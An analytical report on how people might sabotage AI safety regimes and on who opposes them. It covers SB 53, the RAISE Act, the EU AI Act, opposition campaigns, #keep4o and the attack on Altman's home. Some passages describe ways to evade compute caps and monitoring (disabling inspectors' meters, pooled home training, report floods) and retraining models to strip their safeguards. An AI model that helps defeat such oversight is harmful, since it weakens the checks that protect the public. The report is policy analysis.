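# Organised human sabotage of AI safety rules

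## What counts as sabotage of an AI safety regime?

An AI safety regime is a set of rules meant to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, together with the monitoring and enforcement that make them work. Governments began to build such regimes in the mid-2020s. Several of them cover frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time. A small number of companies train these models with very large amounts of computing power, or "compute". Opponents of the rules can argue, lobby, sue and vote against them. They commit sabotage when they act together, in secret or against the law, to stop a regime from working. This report covers sabotage by people; whether AI systems might subvert their own controls is a separate problem.

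How much sabotage someone finds depends on how they define it. They will find it everywhere if they count every well-funded campaign against an AI bill, but very little if they count only violence against inspectors. In either case, they could then draw a conclusion about regulation that rests only on their definition.

### The parts of a regime

A full regime has four parts: rules on what developers must or must not do, reports to an authority on their conduct, inspections by that authority to check the reports, and penalties for violations. Existing laws cover these parts very unevenly.

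According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, California was the first US state to legislate specifically for frontier AI safety. Its law took effect on January 1, 2026. Under the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations (elementary calculations) must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, or face civil penalties that BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, puts at up to $1 million.

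New York's RAISE Act has been enacted but does not take effect until January 1, 2027, according to the official code, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that aligned it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the Department of Financial Services and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

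The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of general-purpose models (models that can serve many different tasks) to document them. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date when the European Commission could start enforcing them by demanding documents, evaluating models itself and imposing fines.

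Some researchers have proposed going further, with an international agreement that would cap the compute a developer may use for a training run and require inspections of data centres to verify the cap. No such agreement is in force.

The two American laws rely heavily on reporting, and neither provides for routine inspection of laboratories. In California, a large developer must describe how it uses outside evaluators and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. It may black out trade secrets in what it publishes if it keeps the full text for five years. The state also protects employees who report dangers and takes incident reports from the public, but officials otherwise depend largely on what the companies tell them.

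California's regime is vulnerable to companies that falsify reports or never send them, and to a shortage of staff who can understand the reports at the office that receives them. It has no measuring equipment to destroy. A compute cap would depend on such equipment and on inspectors, so it would also give saboteurs physical targets.

Penalties can also be small. Large developers in New York will have to file a disclosure statement with the new office and pay a share of its running costs. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026) sets a civil penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file or to correct false information. A year of this penalty would total $365,000, less than 0.1 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company covered, although the statute allows other penalties.

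### Four tests

Sabotage of a safety regime is a deliberate, coordinated act that is unlawful or concealed and is meant to stop a rule from working rather than to change it.

Sabotage must be deliberate, which excludes accidents and incompetence, such as a failure in a company's reporting software. It must also be coordinated, meaning that at least two people act on a shared plan. A lone engineer who wipes an incident log might do as much damage as a conspiracy, but is excluded only because this report is about organised opposition.

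A group passes the third test if it breaks the law or acts in secret. It does not have to do both.

Most of the difficult cases below depend on the fourth test, which is the hardest to apply because it concerns what people intend. To "change" a rule includes getting rid of it, as long as someone with authority over the rule makes the decision, as when a legislature repeals it, a court annuls it or an agency lawfully amends it. A saboteur bypasses that decision, and the rule typically stays on the books but no longer has any effect.

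### The range of opposition

Opposition to a safety rule can be as mild as writing to a legislator or as serious as assaulting an inspector. The examples in this table are invented.

| Form | Example | Deliberate? | Coordinated? | Unlawful or concealed? | Meant to stop the rule working? | Sabotage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | An association of AI companies openly asks legislators to double the deadline for incident reports | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
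| Litigation | Three developers ask a court to strike down the duty to publish a safety framework | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Administrative sabotage | The head of a state AI office and her deputies, who want the law gone, transfer every engineer able to read incident reports and call it a saving | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open defiance | Forty programmers train a model above a legal compute cap, announce it, demand repeal and wait for the police | Yes | Yes | Yes, unlawful | No | No |
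| Evasion | Managers at one company hide a training run above the cap in order to reach the market first | Yes | Yes | Yes, both | No | No |
| Attack on monitoring | Staff at several data centres disable the inspectors' meters, and threaten the inspectors, so that nobody can verify the cap | Yes | Yes | Yes, both | Yes | Yes |

The amount of damage an act does to a rule doesn't determine whether it is sabotage. If the three developers in court win a final judgment, nobody will have to publish anything, which would end the duty to publish more completely than any saboteur could. But the duty's defenders can answer them in court, and the legislature can try again with a better statute. When someone disables the meters, the cap's defenders get no hearing, and the public may go on believing that the cap holds.

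The table leaves out an unusual form of lawful opposition called uncivil obedience. In April 1993, a group of California motorists who wanted the 55-mile-an-hour speed limit repealed protested by obeying it, which infuriated the drivers behind them. *Uncivil Obedience* (2015), by the legal scholars Jessica Bulman-Pozen and David Pozen, defines such an act as one that comes from sincere conviction, communicates criticism of a law or policy, aims to change or disrupt that law or policy, conforms to all applicable law, and draws attention to its own legality while departing from what people expect of those who follow the law. The paper also gives the example of employees who "work to rule". In 2012, after contract talks with American Airlines failed, its pilots began to file every maintenance request that the regulations technically required, and flights ran late.

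Suppose, in an AI version, that a dozen developers agree to report every glitch that could conceivably count as a critical safety incident, submitting thousands of accurate reports a month. New York's statute requires the office to review developers' incident reports but only permits it to review the public's, so officials could set aside a flood of reports from the public but not one from the companies. The plan is deliberate and coordinated, and it may well aim to stop the office from functioning. It fails only the third test, because the developers break no law and hide nothing.

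It is fair to ask whether these developers really hide nothing. Bulman-Pozen and Pozen do not require candour, because an act still communicates criticism if everybody understands its purpose, even while the people behind it deny any wish to disrupt. Developers who file absurd reports and claim to be acting out of excessive caution, when nobody believes them, remain on the lawful side. If they persuade the office that the flood of reports is sincere, they have concealed the one fact that matters, and this is sabotage. Developers who do this merely to save money are not engaged in uncivil obedience, since the definition excludes narrowly commercial conduct, though their reports may be just as lawful.

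### Officials who turn on their own programme

The people who run a regime are often the best placed to stop it from working. David Noll's *Administrative Sabotage* (2022), the main legal study of this practice, defines it as an agency's deliberate attempt to "kill or nullify" a programme that Congress has charged it with administering. Killing a programme means depriving it of the force of law, while nullifying it means leaving it in place without practical effect.

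Noll opens with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created in 2010 to enforce eighteen consumer finance laws. In 2017 President Trump put Mick Mulvaney, who had once sponsored a bill to abolish the bureau, in charge of it. Mulvaney requested no funding for the bureau, installed political appointees to shadow the career chiefs whom civil service law protected, withdrew or delayed major rules on payday lending and overdraft fees, and had the bureau support a lawsuit asking the Supreme Court to invalidate the part of the statute that created the bureau.

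Noll distinguishes sabotage from other agency failures that scholars had already named. A slacking agency does too little, a drifting agency carries out the statute in a direction the legislature would not have chosen, and a captured agency serves the industry it regulates. None of these requires a wish to end the programme, though a captured agency may also engage in sabotage if the industry directs it to. Noll gives the example of an imaginary order to the US tax service to audit ten thousand rich taxpayers a year. The service would be slacking if it did not do the audits, and engaging in sabotage if it also dismissed everyone capable of doing them, because the next director could not simply restart the audits.

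Administrative sabotage is plainly deliberate and meant to stop a programme working. It is usually coordinated too, since in Noll's account agencies do it because presidents ask them to. The third test, "unlawful or concealed", is harder to apply. Noll places the practice in a legal grey area because it conflicts with the president's constitutional duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed, yet courts seldom stop it. It uses the ordinary tools of administration, such as budgets, appointments and office moves. Officials can easily give a technical reason for using them, and judges are reluctant to examine the motives of another branch of government. Nor is the intent always concealed, as Mulvaney was fairly open about his views. This form of sabotage therefore sometimes meets the third test only if we treat it as unlawful without a court ruling. It still seems right to count it. A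 developer who asks a court to annul a safety rule only has to comply with it in the meantime, but the officials who administer the rule hold their powers in order to carry it out, and they act against that purpose if they join the lawsuit.

Officials accused of this say in their defence that voters elected the president who appointed them. Mulvaney, for example, told bankers that elections have consequences. Noll replies that Congress as a whole represents practically the same voters as the president, that its statutes must pass many more veto points, and that the electoral rules let a candidate win the presidency with the support of as little as a quarter of the national electorate. This is a good answer to an official who disables a law that the legislature has left in place, but it doesn't apply to a newly elected legislature that repeals the law. A governor of New York who campaigned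 against the RAISE Act could properly ask for its repeal, but not instruct the new office to leave the incident reports unopened.

### Defiance, evasion and what people reject

Outside government, the forty programmers and the managers with the hidden training run both break a compute cap and do it equal damage. The programmers want the public to know what they did, while the managers would be ruined if the public found out. The managers may even like the cap, provided that it binds their competitors. Neither group is trying to make the regime fail, but it may fail anyway, because a cap can become meaningless if enough companies cheat for profit.

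People who do mean to defy an authority differ in their attitudes to it, which may affect what they do next. In *Defiance in Taxation and Governance*, the psychologist Valerie Braithwaite (2009) used several datasets, collected over five years, on how people regard tax authorities, and found two kinds of defiance. Resistant defiers object to an authority's rules or how it administers them, but would accept the same authority if it behaved fairly. Dismissive defiers deny that the authority has any right to interfere, so no improvement in its conduct would win them over.

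In the case of AI, a resister might complain that the incident office publishes confidential reports, or that it treats a small laboratory like a very large one. A dismissive person would hold that no government may tell people what to compute. Braithwaite's distinction does not separate sabotage from other opposition, because it describes postures rather than acts. A dismissive person may only ignore the authority, and a resister may break the law in anger. But the distinction is relevant to the fourth test, which is whether opponents want the rule changed or want it to stop working, because someone who rejects the authority outright has little reason to ask it for amendments.

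The two kinds call for different responses. Braithwaite thinks resisters want a voice and a fair process, and will often put up with an outcome they dislike if they get them. In *Motivations for Tax Compliance*, Tan and Braithwaite (2018) similarly concluded that fair treatment could reduce resistance among small businesses in New Zealand, but that deeper questioning of why an authority exists was hard to manage. They advised authorities to earn trust before that questioning set in. Tax is an imperfect guide to AI because almost everyone pays it every year, while the frontier AI laws bind a few very large companies with their own lawyers.

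People also move between the two postures. Braithwaite describes a television interview with an Australian cleric, Sheikh Mohammed Omran, after police raids under new anti-terrorism laws in 2005. He began by criticising how the raids were carried out and said that he never broke Australian law. Asked whether the new laws might cover his own past remarks, and then what might drive young men to violence, he ended up describing injustice as a sickness that could destroy a society. Braithwaite allows that he was presumably describing other people's feelings by then, but the target had shifted from one law to the whole system of government. She warns that authorities who cannot tell the two postures apart misread people, and that some have used anti-terrorism powers against peaceful protesters. A regulator that treated every critic of an AI law as a potential saboteur would be making the same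 mistake, and might well push some of them into sabotage.

### Disputed cases

Suppose that several developers pay for advertisements urging the repeal of incident reporting, and route the money through a non-profit organisation that need not name its donors. The campaign is deliberate, coordinated and concealed, and in the United States it may be entirely lawful. It meets three of the tests for sabotage but fails the fourth, because legislators still decide whether to repeal the reporting rule, which works in full until they do. One serious objection is that the secrecy spoils their decision, since voters who do not know who is paying cannot discount the message. That is a reason to require disclosure of political money, but it does not make the campaign sabotage. The same donors would be committing sabotage if they secretly paid an official in the incident office to lose files.

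Motive is a second source of dispute. Braithwaite, drawing on a long line of research into how offenders excuse themselves, points out that people who defy an authority tell stories in which they are not the villains. They say that nobody was hurt, that their critics are worse, or that a higher loyalty demanded it. A company that concealed a training run for profit may claim, once caught, that it was defending scientific freedom. What people say afterwards about their aims is therefore weak evidence, and plans, messages and payments from before the act are better. Groups also have mixed motives. To decide whether a group's conduct is uncivil obedience, Bulman-Pozen and Pozen look to the purposes of most of the members, or at least of the leaders, and the same rule works for sabotage. A conspiracy to disable inspectors' meters is still sabotage, rather than mere evasion, if two of its members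 also hoped to make money.

The last difficulty is that some sabotage may be morally right. The philosopher John Rawls, whose account Bulman-Pozen and Pozen describe alongside its rivals, held that civil disobedience is public, non-violent and conscientious, and that people who practise it accept punishment to show their respect for the law. The forty programmers fit that description. Joseph Raz and Kimberley Brownlee require less openness. They hold that a group can act in secret, so that the police can't prevent the act, and still be engaged in civil disobedience if it later admits what it did and explains why. Hugo Bedau's definition even includes an intent to frustrate a law. A group that disabled the meters at night and published its members' names and reasons in the morning could therefore meet all four tests for sabotage and, on these more permissive accounts, also be engaged in civil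 disobedience.

The word "sabotage" must therefore describe an act without settling whether it was justified. Noll takes the same position on sabotage by officials. He imagines a president in the 1850s using the executive branch to undermine the Fugitive Slave Act, which required the return of people who had escaped from slavery. This would have been sabotage in the full sense, and nobody would condemn it today. Noll claims only that extraordinary circumstances can justify such an act even though it conflicts with the constitutional order. Rawls tried to specify the circumstances that justify civil disobedience, limiting it to cases of clear and substantial injustice where other means have failed. Raz objected that such a list of conditions would turn an exceptional act into a routine entitlement.

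By Rawls's standard, disobeying a duty to publish a safety framework would be hard to justify, since the duty takes little from anyone and its opponents can turn to the courts and the legislature. An international cap on compute, enforced by inspectors against people whose own governments never agreed to it, would be a closer case. An opponent who believed the cap was delaying a cure for his daughter's illness would think disobedience clearly justified.

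## Who opposes AI safety rules, and does anyone advocate breaking them?

Opponents of AI safety rules have little in common. They include companies protecting their returns, politicians who worry about China, programmers who fear that a few firms will control AI, people who want AI to develop as fast as possible, and a few who would welcome machines as humanity's successors. Some users also campaign against the restrictions that companies place on their models. Several of these groups hold beliefs that a determined person could use to justify breaking the law.

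### Companies, investors and competition with China

AI companies have a financial motive to oppose rules that delay their models or add to their costs, but they seldom cite profit in their public arguments. In August 2024, California's legislature was considering SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of the state's present law. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to the bill's sponsor that it would slow innovation and could drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government, not the states, should handle frontier risks.

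The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz made a better argument in *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024), that bad regulation favours large established companies over start-ups. A rule that only the largest companies can afford to follow shields them from competition, whether or not it makes anyone safer. This objection is strong against a licence that every developer would need, but weak against California's law, which reserves its heaviest duties for the largest companies. Andreessen and Horowitz proposed to oppose such regulation by supporting politicians who favour start-ups, and their firm later gave heavily to a super PAC, a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections.

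Companies sometimes publicly refuse to adopt a rule. In July 2025, Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced that the company would not sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. He thought the code went beyond the AI Act and left developers unsure of their legal position. Signing was voluntary, so Meta broke no rule by refusing, and the Act bound it either way.

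Other opponents are mainly concerned about China. US Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan*, published that July, describes AI development as a race the United States has to win. On this view, a rule that binds only American companies slows them down without slowing their Chinese rivals, and may leave the most powerful systems in the hands of a less careful government. The argument is much weaker against a treaty that China also obeys, provided that each side can check the other's compliance.

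People who hold this view also do not object to enforcement as such. The Action Plan proposes verifying the location of advanced chips to keep them out of rival countries, and a compute cap would need similar monitoring. Many people who hold this view are in public office, so the form of sabotage open to them is administrative. The Action Plan calls for agencies to revise or repeal rules that hold AI back, which they would have to do in public, and does not recommend administrative sabotage.

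### Jeremy Howard and the compute limit

Open-source advocates want developers to publish the weights of their models, which are the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can run and modify them. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research and teaching group fast.ai, made one of the fullest cases for this position in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He began the essay as a critical review of *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper that had proposed safety standards for the most capable models and possibly a licence to develop them.

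Howard argues that the maker of a general-purpose model, like the maker of a computer or a pen, can't guarantee that nobody will use it to do harm. A regulator who demands that guarantee must keep the model itself from the public and allow access only through a restricted service such as ChatGPT. The few people with full access then have far more power than everyone else. If AI becomes extremely powerful, Howard thinks, rivals will do almost anything to close the gap. Some will train their own models, which he said would cost about $100 million at the time, and others will resort to theft, bribery or blackmail. The rule would therefore fail to keep the technology from dangerous people, and would leave the rest of society without access to it or any means of defending itself.

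As one step in this argument, Howard writes that limits on training compute are "impossible to enforce" because people around the world can connect their machines and train a model together. The processors that train AI models also run computer games, and by his account, gamers owned more of this capacity than AI developers did in 2023. (Companies have built data centres rapidly since then, so this may no longer be true.) Gamers would only need to install a small program to join. Howard admits that such a campaign would be difficult to organise, but points to Folding@home and SETI@home, two projects in which volunteers let scientists use their computers for research.

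All of this is a prediction about what people could do. Howard does not ask anyone to start such a campaign, and in July 2023 there was no compute cap to break. He addresses his recommendations to lawmakers, and they suggest that he does not want AI law to fail. He wants lawmakers to regulate how people use AI rather than how they develop it, to hold people liable for the harm they do with it, and to require disclosure from anyone who connects an AI system to sensitive infrastructure, with advance safety checks for the riskiest connections.

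Two passages come closer to disobedience. In the first, Howard describes a plan by the programmer George Hotz to build a home training machine that would draw no more power than an electric car charger. Hotz had asked how much power a person could get into a house "without arousing suspicion", which suggests he expected someone to be watching. Howard mentions the plan with apparent sympathy, as evidence that developers want ordinary people to be able to keep training models. In the second, he says history shows that violence is the only way to undo massive differences in power and wealth, and quotes John F. Kennedy's remark that those who make peaceful revolution impossible make violent revolution inevitable. Howard is warning lawmakers about what their rules might provoke, and he adds that under enough surveillance even violence might not work.

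Someone who reads a prediction that a rule will be unenforceable may feel freer to break it, but the research that Howard cites can have the same effect. Yo Shavit, a co-author of the white paper, had pointed out in his own work on monitoring chips that enforcing such rules exhaustively would mean policing citizens' personal computers, which he considered ethically unacceptable. Shavit wants compute rules to work, and he helped Howard improve the essay. Safety researchers are among the main people who describe loopholes, so describing one should not count as advocating its use.

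If a cap came into force, volunteers who trained a model above it would be saboteurs only if they meant to make the cap unworkable. Even if their machines could match a data centre, that would not make Howard their organiser.

Howard's alternative is also in tension with another of his claims. He says that developing a model cannot be harmful because a model does nothing until someone uses it, but he also says that models are trivially easy to copy and steal. If both are true, a developer who trains a dangerous model puts it within reach of thieves, who will ignore any rule about use. Howard would reply that openness gives defenders the same tools as attackers. That may be right where defence is about as easy as attack, as he thinks it often is in computer security. It is less reassuring for a weapon that is much easier to use than to stop.

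### Accelerationists and the successors of humanity

Effective accelerationists ("e/acc") believe that technology should progress as fast as possible. The movement's founding text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), appeared under the pseudonyms Beff Jezos and bayeslord. *Forbes* later identified Beff Jezos as the physicist Guillaume Verdon. The *Notes* draw on a theory in physics that life arises because matter tends to organise itself in ways that use more energy. The movement believes that markets and technology continue this process, and that attempts to stop it are futile.

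Andreessen gave a more practical reason in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He argued that AI can save lives, so slowing it down causes deaths, which he called a form of murder. The argument is powerful because he denies that delay is the safe choice. However, he counts the people who die waiting for a cure but not those who might die if rapid development went wrong, so his argument cannot settle whether a particular rule causes more deaths than it prevents.

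Andreessen's claim about murder is also the one in this literature that could most easily justify sabotage. Most people think it permissible to break the law to stop a murder, and someone who took Andreessen literally might extend this to disabling an inspector's equipment. Andreessen himself does not, and he writes that the movement's enemies are bad ideas rather than bad people. The belief that progress is unstoppable gives no reason for sabotage, since it implies that safety rules cannot stop progress anyway, though accelerationists who campaign against AI laws seem to suspect that the laws could work.

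A few people go further and would accept AI taking humanity's place. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, has defended this view since at least 2023, when he gave a talk called *AI Succession*. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that succession is inevitable because no single authority speaks for humanity or imposes an agreed plan on it, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He suggests that people could see their successors as offspring to be proud of.

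The first of Sutton's steps, that humanity has no common authority, is the one that matters to regulation. He doesn't tell people to prevent such an authority, and an effective international agreement on AI would be evidence against his forecast. He prefers voluntary cooperation to central control, so he has a reason to argue against a global cap but no obvious reason to attack one.

Google co-founder Larry Page's views are known only at second hand. According to the physicist Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017), Page told Elon Musk at a party that digital life was the natural next step in cosmic evolution, that people should let digital minds go free rather than try to stop or enslave them, and that Musk was being "speciesist". A person who believed this completely might see a safety regime as oppressing future beings, and might feel the kind of higher loyalty that Braithwaite noted people often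 appeal to when they defy an authority. But Tegmark was recalling a private argument from years before any frontier AI law existed, and his account does not mention breaking rules.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Users of a particular model can have a more personal reason to resist restrictions. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. It was ChatGPT's default model until August 7, 2025, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it for most users. Thousands of people protested, many under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI restored the model within days. OpenAI (2026) said when announcing the model's final retirement that it had brought GPT-4o back because some paying subscribers needed more time to adapt their work and preferred the model's style. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on February 13, 2026.

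Many users were mourning the model. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts from the first days of the protest. In about 13 per cent of them, users described depending on the model for practical purposes such as work, and in about 27 per cent they described an emotional attachment to it. Users were more likely to mention rights in posts where they said that OpenAI had taken away their choice. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and Lai warns that the analysis shows an association rather than a cause.

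Some members of the campaign also opposed a safety measure. In September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could move a conversation on a sensitive or emotional topic to a different model from the one the user had chosen. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers 61,846 public posts with the hashtag, written from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 27,560 that made a specific demand, about 21 per cent objected to this routing or to other changes in the model's behaviour. 46 per cent asked OpenAI to explain itself and take responsibility, and 42 per cent asked it to keep the model available. Under 4 per cent asked for long-term preservation or independent use, for instance through the release of the weights.

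Members used conventional methods. They signed petitions, gathered testimonials, surveyed 604 users and posted letters to San Francisco. One petition, *Save GPT-4o* (2026), asked OpenAI to make the model open-source. TechRadar's *'I'm grieving'* reported almost 21,000 signatures on a petition to bring GPT-4o back. The movement also sent a written submission to a United Nations dialogue on AI governance, according to *The Hidden Cost of Forced Deprecation*, a post on a Google developer forum.

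The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), issued three days before the shutdown, demanded continued access, the release of the weights and a signed apology. It also called for a "Safety Waiver" for users with disabilities, who it claimed suffered most from the routing, and asked the Federal Trade Commission and a Senate committee to investigate OpenAI. The release makes careless claims, such as that Lai's study "proves" the uprising was mathematically predictable. But its most drastic threat was that members would cancel their subscriptions together on February 13 if the company did not give in.

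This was lawful opposition under the four tests for sabotage. The campaign was deliberate and coordinated, but it worked in the open, broke no law mentioned in these accounts, and asked OpenAI to change its own decision. The demand for the weights was also lawful opposition, even though releasing them would have let anyone run GPT-4o without the company's safeguards. The case is weak evidence about how people would treat a regulator, because the rule at issue was a company's policy rather than a law. Still, a large group lost something they cared about and, as far as the public record shows, responded only with protest.

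Wu left out replies and could not include posts that users had deleted or hidden. A language model sorted the demands into ten types, none of them specifically for calls to unlawful action, and Wu had not yet tested the model's reliability. Wu could therefore have missed a few calls to break into OpenAI's systems, either among the 377 posts labelled "other" or in private chats.

Other users remove restrictions themselves. The programmer Eric Hartford, who published versions of open models retrained to refuse fewer requests, argued in *Uncensored Models* (2023) that a model running on his own computer should do what he wants. Retraining a model this way is generally lawful if its licence allows it. If a law required open models to keep their safeguards, the same activity would become evasion or open defiance, even if Hartford's views stayed the same.

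### Fanaticism and violence

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on the causes of mass violence, identifies three markers for judging which believers might go to extremes: absolute certainty about facts and morals, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means necessary. The markers reinforce one another, because people who are certain that they are fighting evil and that victory will bring utopia come to see compromise as betrayal and ordinary moral limits as obstacles. They may also compete to prove their loyalty by adopting more extreme views.

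The essay treats fanaticism as a matter of degree, most dangerous when all three markers are present. Someone who hates an enemy but rejects violence will do little harm, and someone who doubts his own beliefs may still change his mind. Strong conviction alone isn't enough. Martin Luther King, for example, held radical views for his time but sought allies across racial lines and rejected violence.

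None of the opponents described so far shows all three markers. Howard shows none of them, as he repeatedly says that nobody knows how AI will develop and asks for humility and wide consultation. Sutton is confident but names no enemy. Andreessen is confident and combative, but he criticises ideas and works through politics. The #keep4o movement comes closest on the second marker because it talks of calculated cruelty and a "Safety" priesthood, but it also appealed to a Senate committee, which a group that thought the whole system irredeemably evil would not do. Some China hawks divide the world into friends and enemies, but they want their own government to act for them.

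These results are less reassuring than they may seem, because the markers are meant to explain mass killing, and sabotaging a reporting rule requires much less hatred, perhaps none. The essay lists ten of the worst atrocities since 1800 and attributes one of them, the killing in King Leopold's Congo, mainly to greed. Executives who falsified safety reports to protect their returns could likewise seriously damage a safety regime without being fanatics.

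The person who best fits the description seems to have feared AI rather than regulation. Early on April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's San Francisco home. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a Texan who had written online about AI causing human extinction. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction* (2026) quotes one of his essays, which praises a "Warrior" willing to kill for his ideas. IBTimes UK's *Suspect Who Threw Molotov at Sam Altman's Mansion Motivated By Anti-AI Stance* reports that he faces charges including attempted murder and arson, and that officers recovered a document attacking AI and AI company executives. He had posted 34 messages on the server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack and said he had no other involvement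 with the group.

It is unclear whether the firebomb attack on Altman's home was coordinated. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that detectives were looking for a young woman who had called the suspect's hotel to ask for a late checkout. Two days after the attack, someone fired a shot at Altman's property from a passing car. Police arrested two people, but IBTimes UK found no confirmed link between the incidents. When the firebombing suspect appeared in court in July, a judge set a date for a preliminary hearing and new details emerged about his mental health (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears*, 2026).

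People have also plotted attacks on data centres, though not always because of AI. In 2021 Seth Aaron Pendley, another Texan, pleaded guilty to plotting to blow up an Amazon data centre in Virginia. He was angry at the American government and hoped to knock out much of the internet.

The firebombing suggests that beliefs about AI can lead someone to commit a serious crime. But its target was a company building AI, and someone who wants to stop AI development has little reason to attack rules that restrain it. Such attacks are therefore not evidence that opponents of safety rules are turning violent.

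### What silence can show

No call for sabotage appears in Kwon's letter, Andreessen's writings, the Action Plan, the accelerationists' *Notes*, Howard's essay, Sutton's argument or the #keep4o press release. How strongly this suggests that nobody was planning sabotage depends on whether people planning it would have said so in public.

A plan that needs thousands of volunteers, such as pooling home computers to break a cap, has to recruit them, and recruiting leaves traces. Five managers who agree to falsify a report have every reason to keep it secret. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10 per cent chance that a group is planning sabotage. If the group is a mass movement that would reveal such a plan publicly 80 per cent of the time, finding no trace lowers the probability to about 2 per cent. If it is a handful of managers who would reveal their plan only 5 per cent of the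 time, the probability falls only to about 9.5 per cent, so finding no trace is almost no evidence against such a plan.

Another reason for caution is that the rules now in force give people little to disobey. Opponents who only argue and lobby today might break stricter rules, and their publications so far do not show how many would.

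## How have opponents fought AI rules by political means?

In the United States, opponents of AI safety rules have pressed a governor to veto a bill, asked Congress to override state laws, supported an executive order against them and spent tens of millions of dollars on elections. In Europe, they have lobbied to narrow and postpone the AI Act. They have delayed and weakened several rules this way, but have rarely got rid of one.

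### The veto of SB 1047

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training, keep the ability to shut the model down, take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who did not comply.

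OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed California's 2024 AI safety bill, SB 1047, through letters, lobbying and a public campaign. Eight California Democrats in Congress asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it, and former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi also opposed it. The opponents won concessions before the final vote. Legislators dropped a planned agency, limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred, and removed criminal penalties for false statements to the state. The bill passed at the end of August, and Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

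Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them for something dangerous. He thought that smaller, specialised models could be just as harmful and that the bill might give the public a false sense of security. He asked a group of experts to advise on a replacement, and a year later he signed SB 53, the law now in force. The veto delayed supporters by about a year, and they lost the compulsory audits and the shutdown requirement.

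### The moratorium and the executive order

Opponents next tried to block AI laws in all the states at once. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate version would instead have withheld federal broadband funds from states that regulated AI. Supporters warned that America would otherwise lose the AI race to China, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), a legal essay that disputes this argument.

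Abiri replies that a lead gained by deregulating would not last, because the measured performance gap between American and Chinese models had shrunk from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in thirteen months. This is good evidence against sacrificing safety for a permanent advantage, but supporters of the moratorium could use the same figures to argue the opposite, since a short delay can erase a narrow lead. Neither side can settle the matter without knowing how much a particular rule would slow developers down.

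The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 on July 1, 2025, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. Opposition was weaker than that vote suggests. Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main sponsor, had negotiated a five-year version with Senator Marsha Blackburn, and most of its supporters gave up only after she abandoned the deal. Republican leaders tried again that autumn to pass a moratorium, through the annual defence bill, but failed.

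President Trump then acted alone by signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order told the attorney general to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. It also denied part of a federal broadband programme's money to states whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous". The order works through lawsuits and the threat of lost money because a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has opposed the administration on this ground at every stage, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

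In March 2026 the White House published a framework for a national standard that would place few burdens on companies. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement that would treat some state AI laws as already overridden where they conflict with federal regulation. EPIC answered that the commission has no power to override state law.

These measures may have had more effect through pressure than through the courts. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it, but in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the new law dropped many testing and safety requirements. The lawsuits may have hastened the change but cannot fully explain it, because Polis had doubts about the original law when he signed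 it and legislators had already postponed it once.

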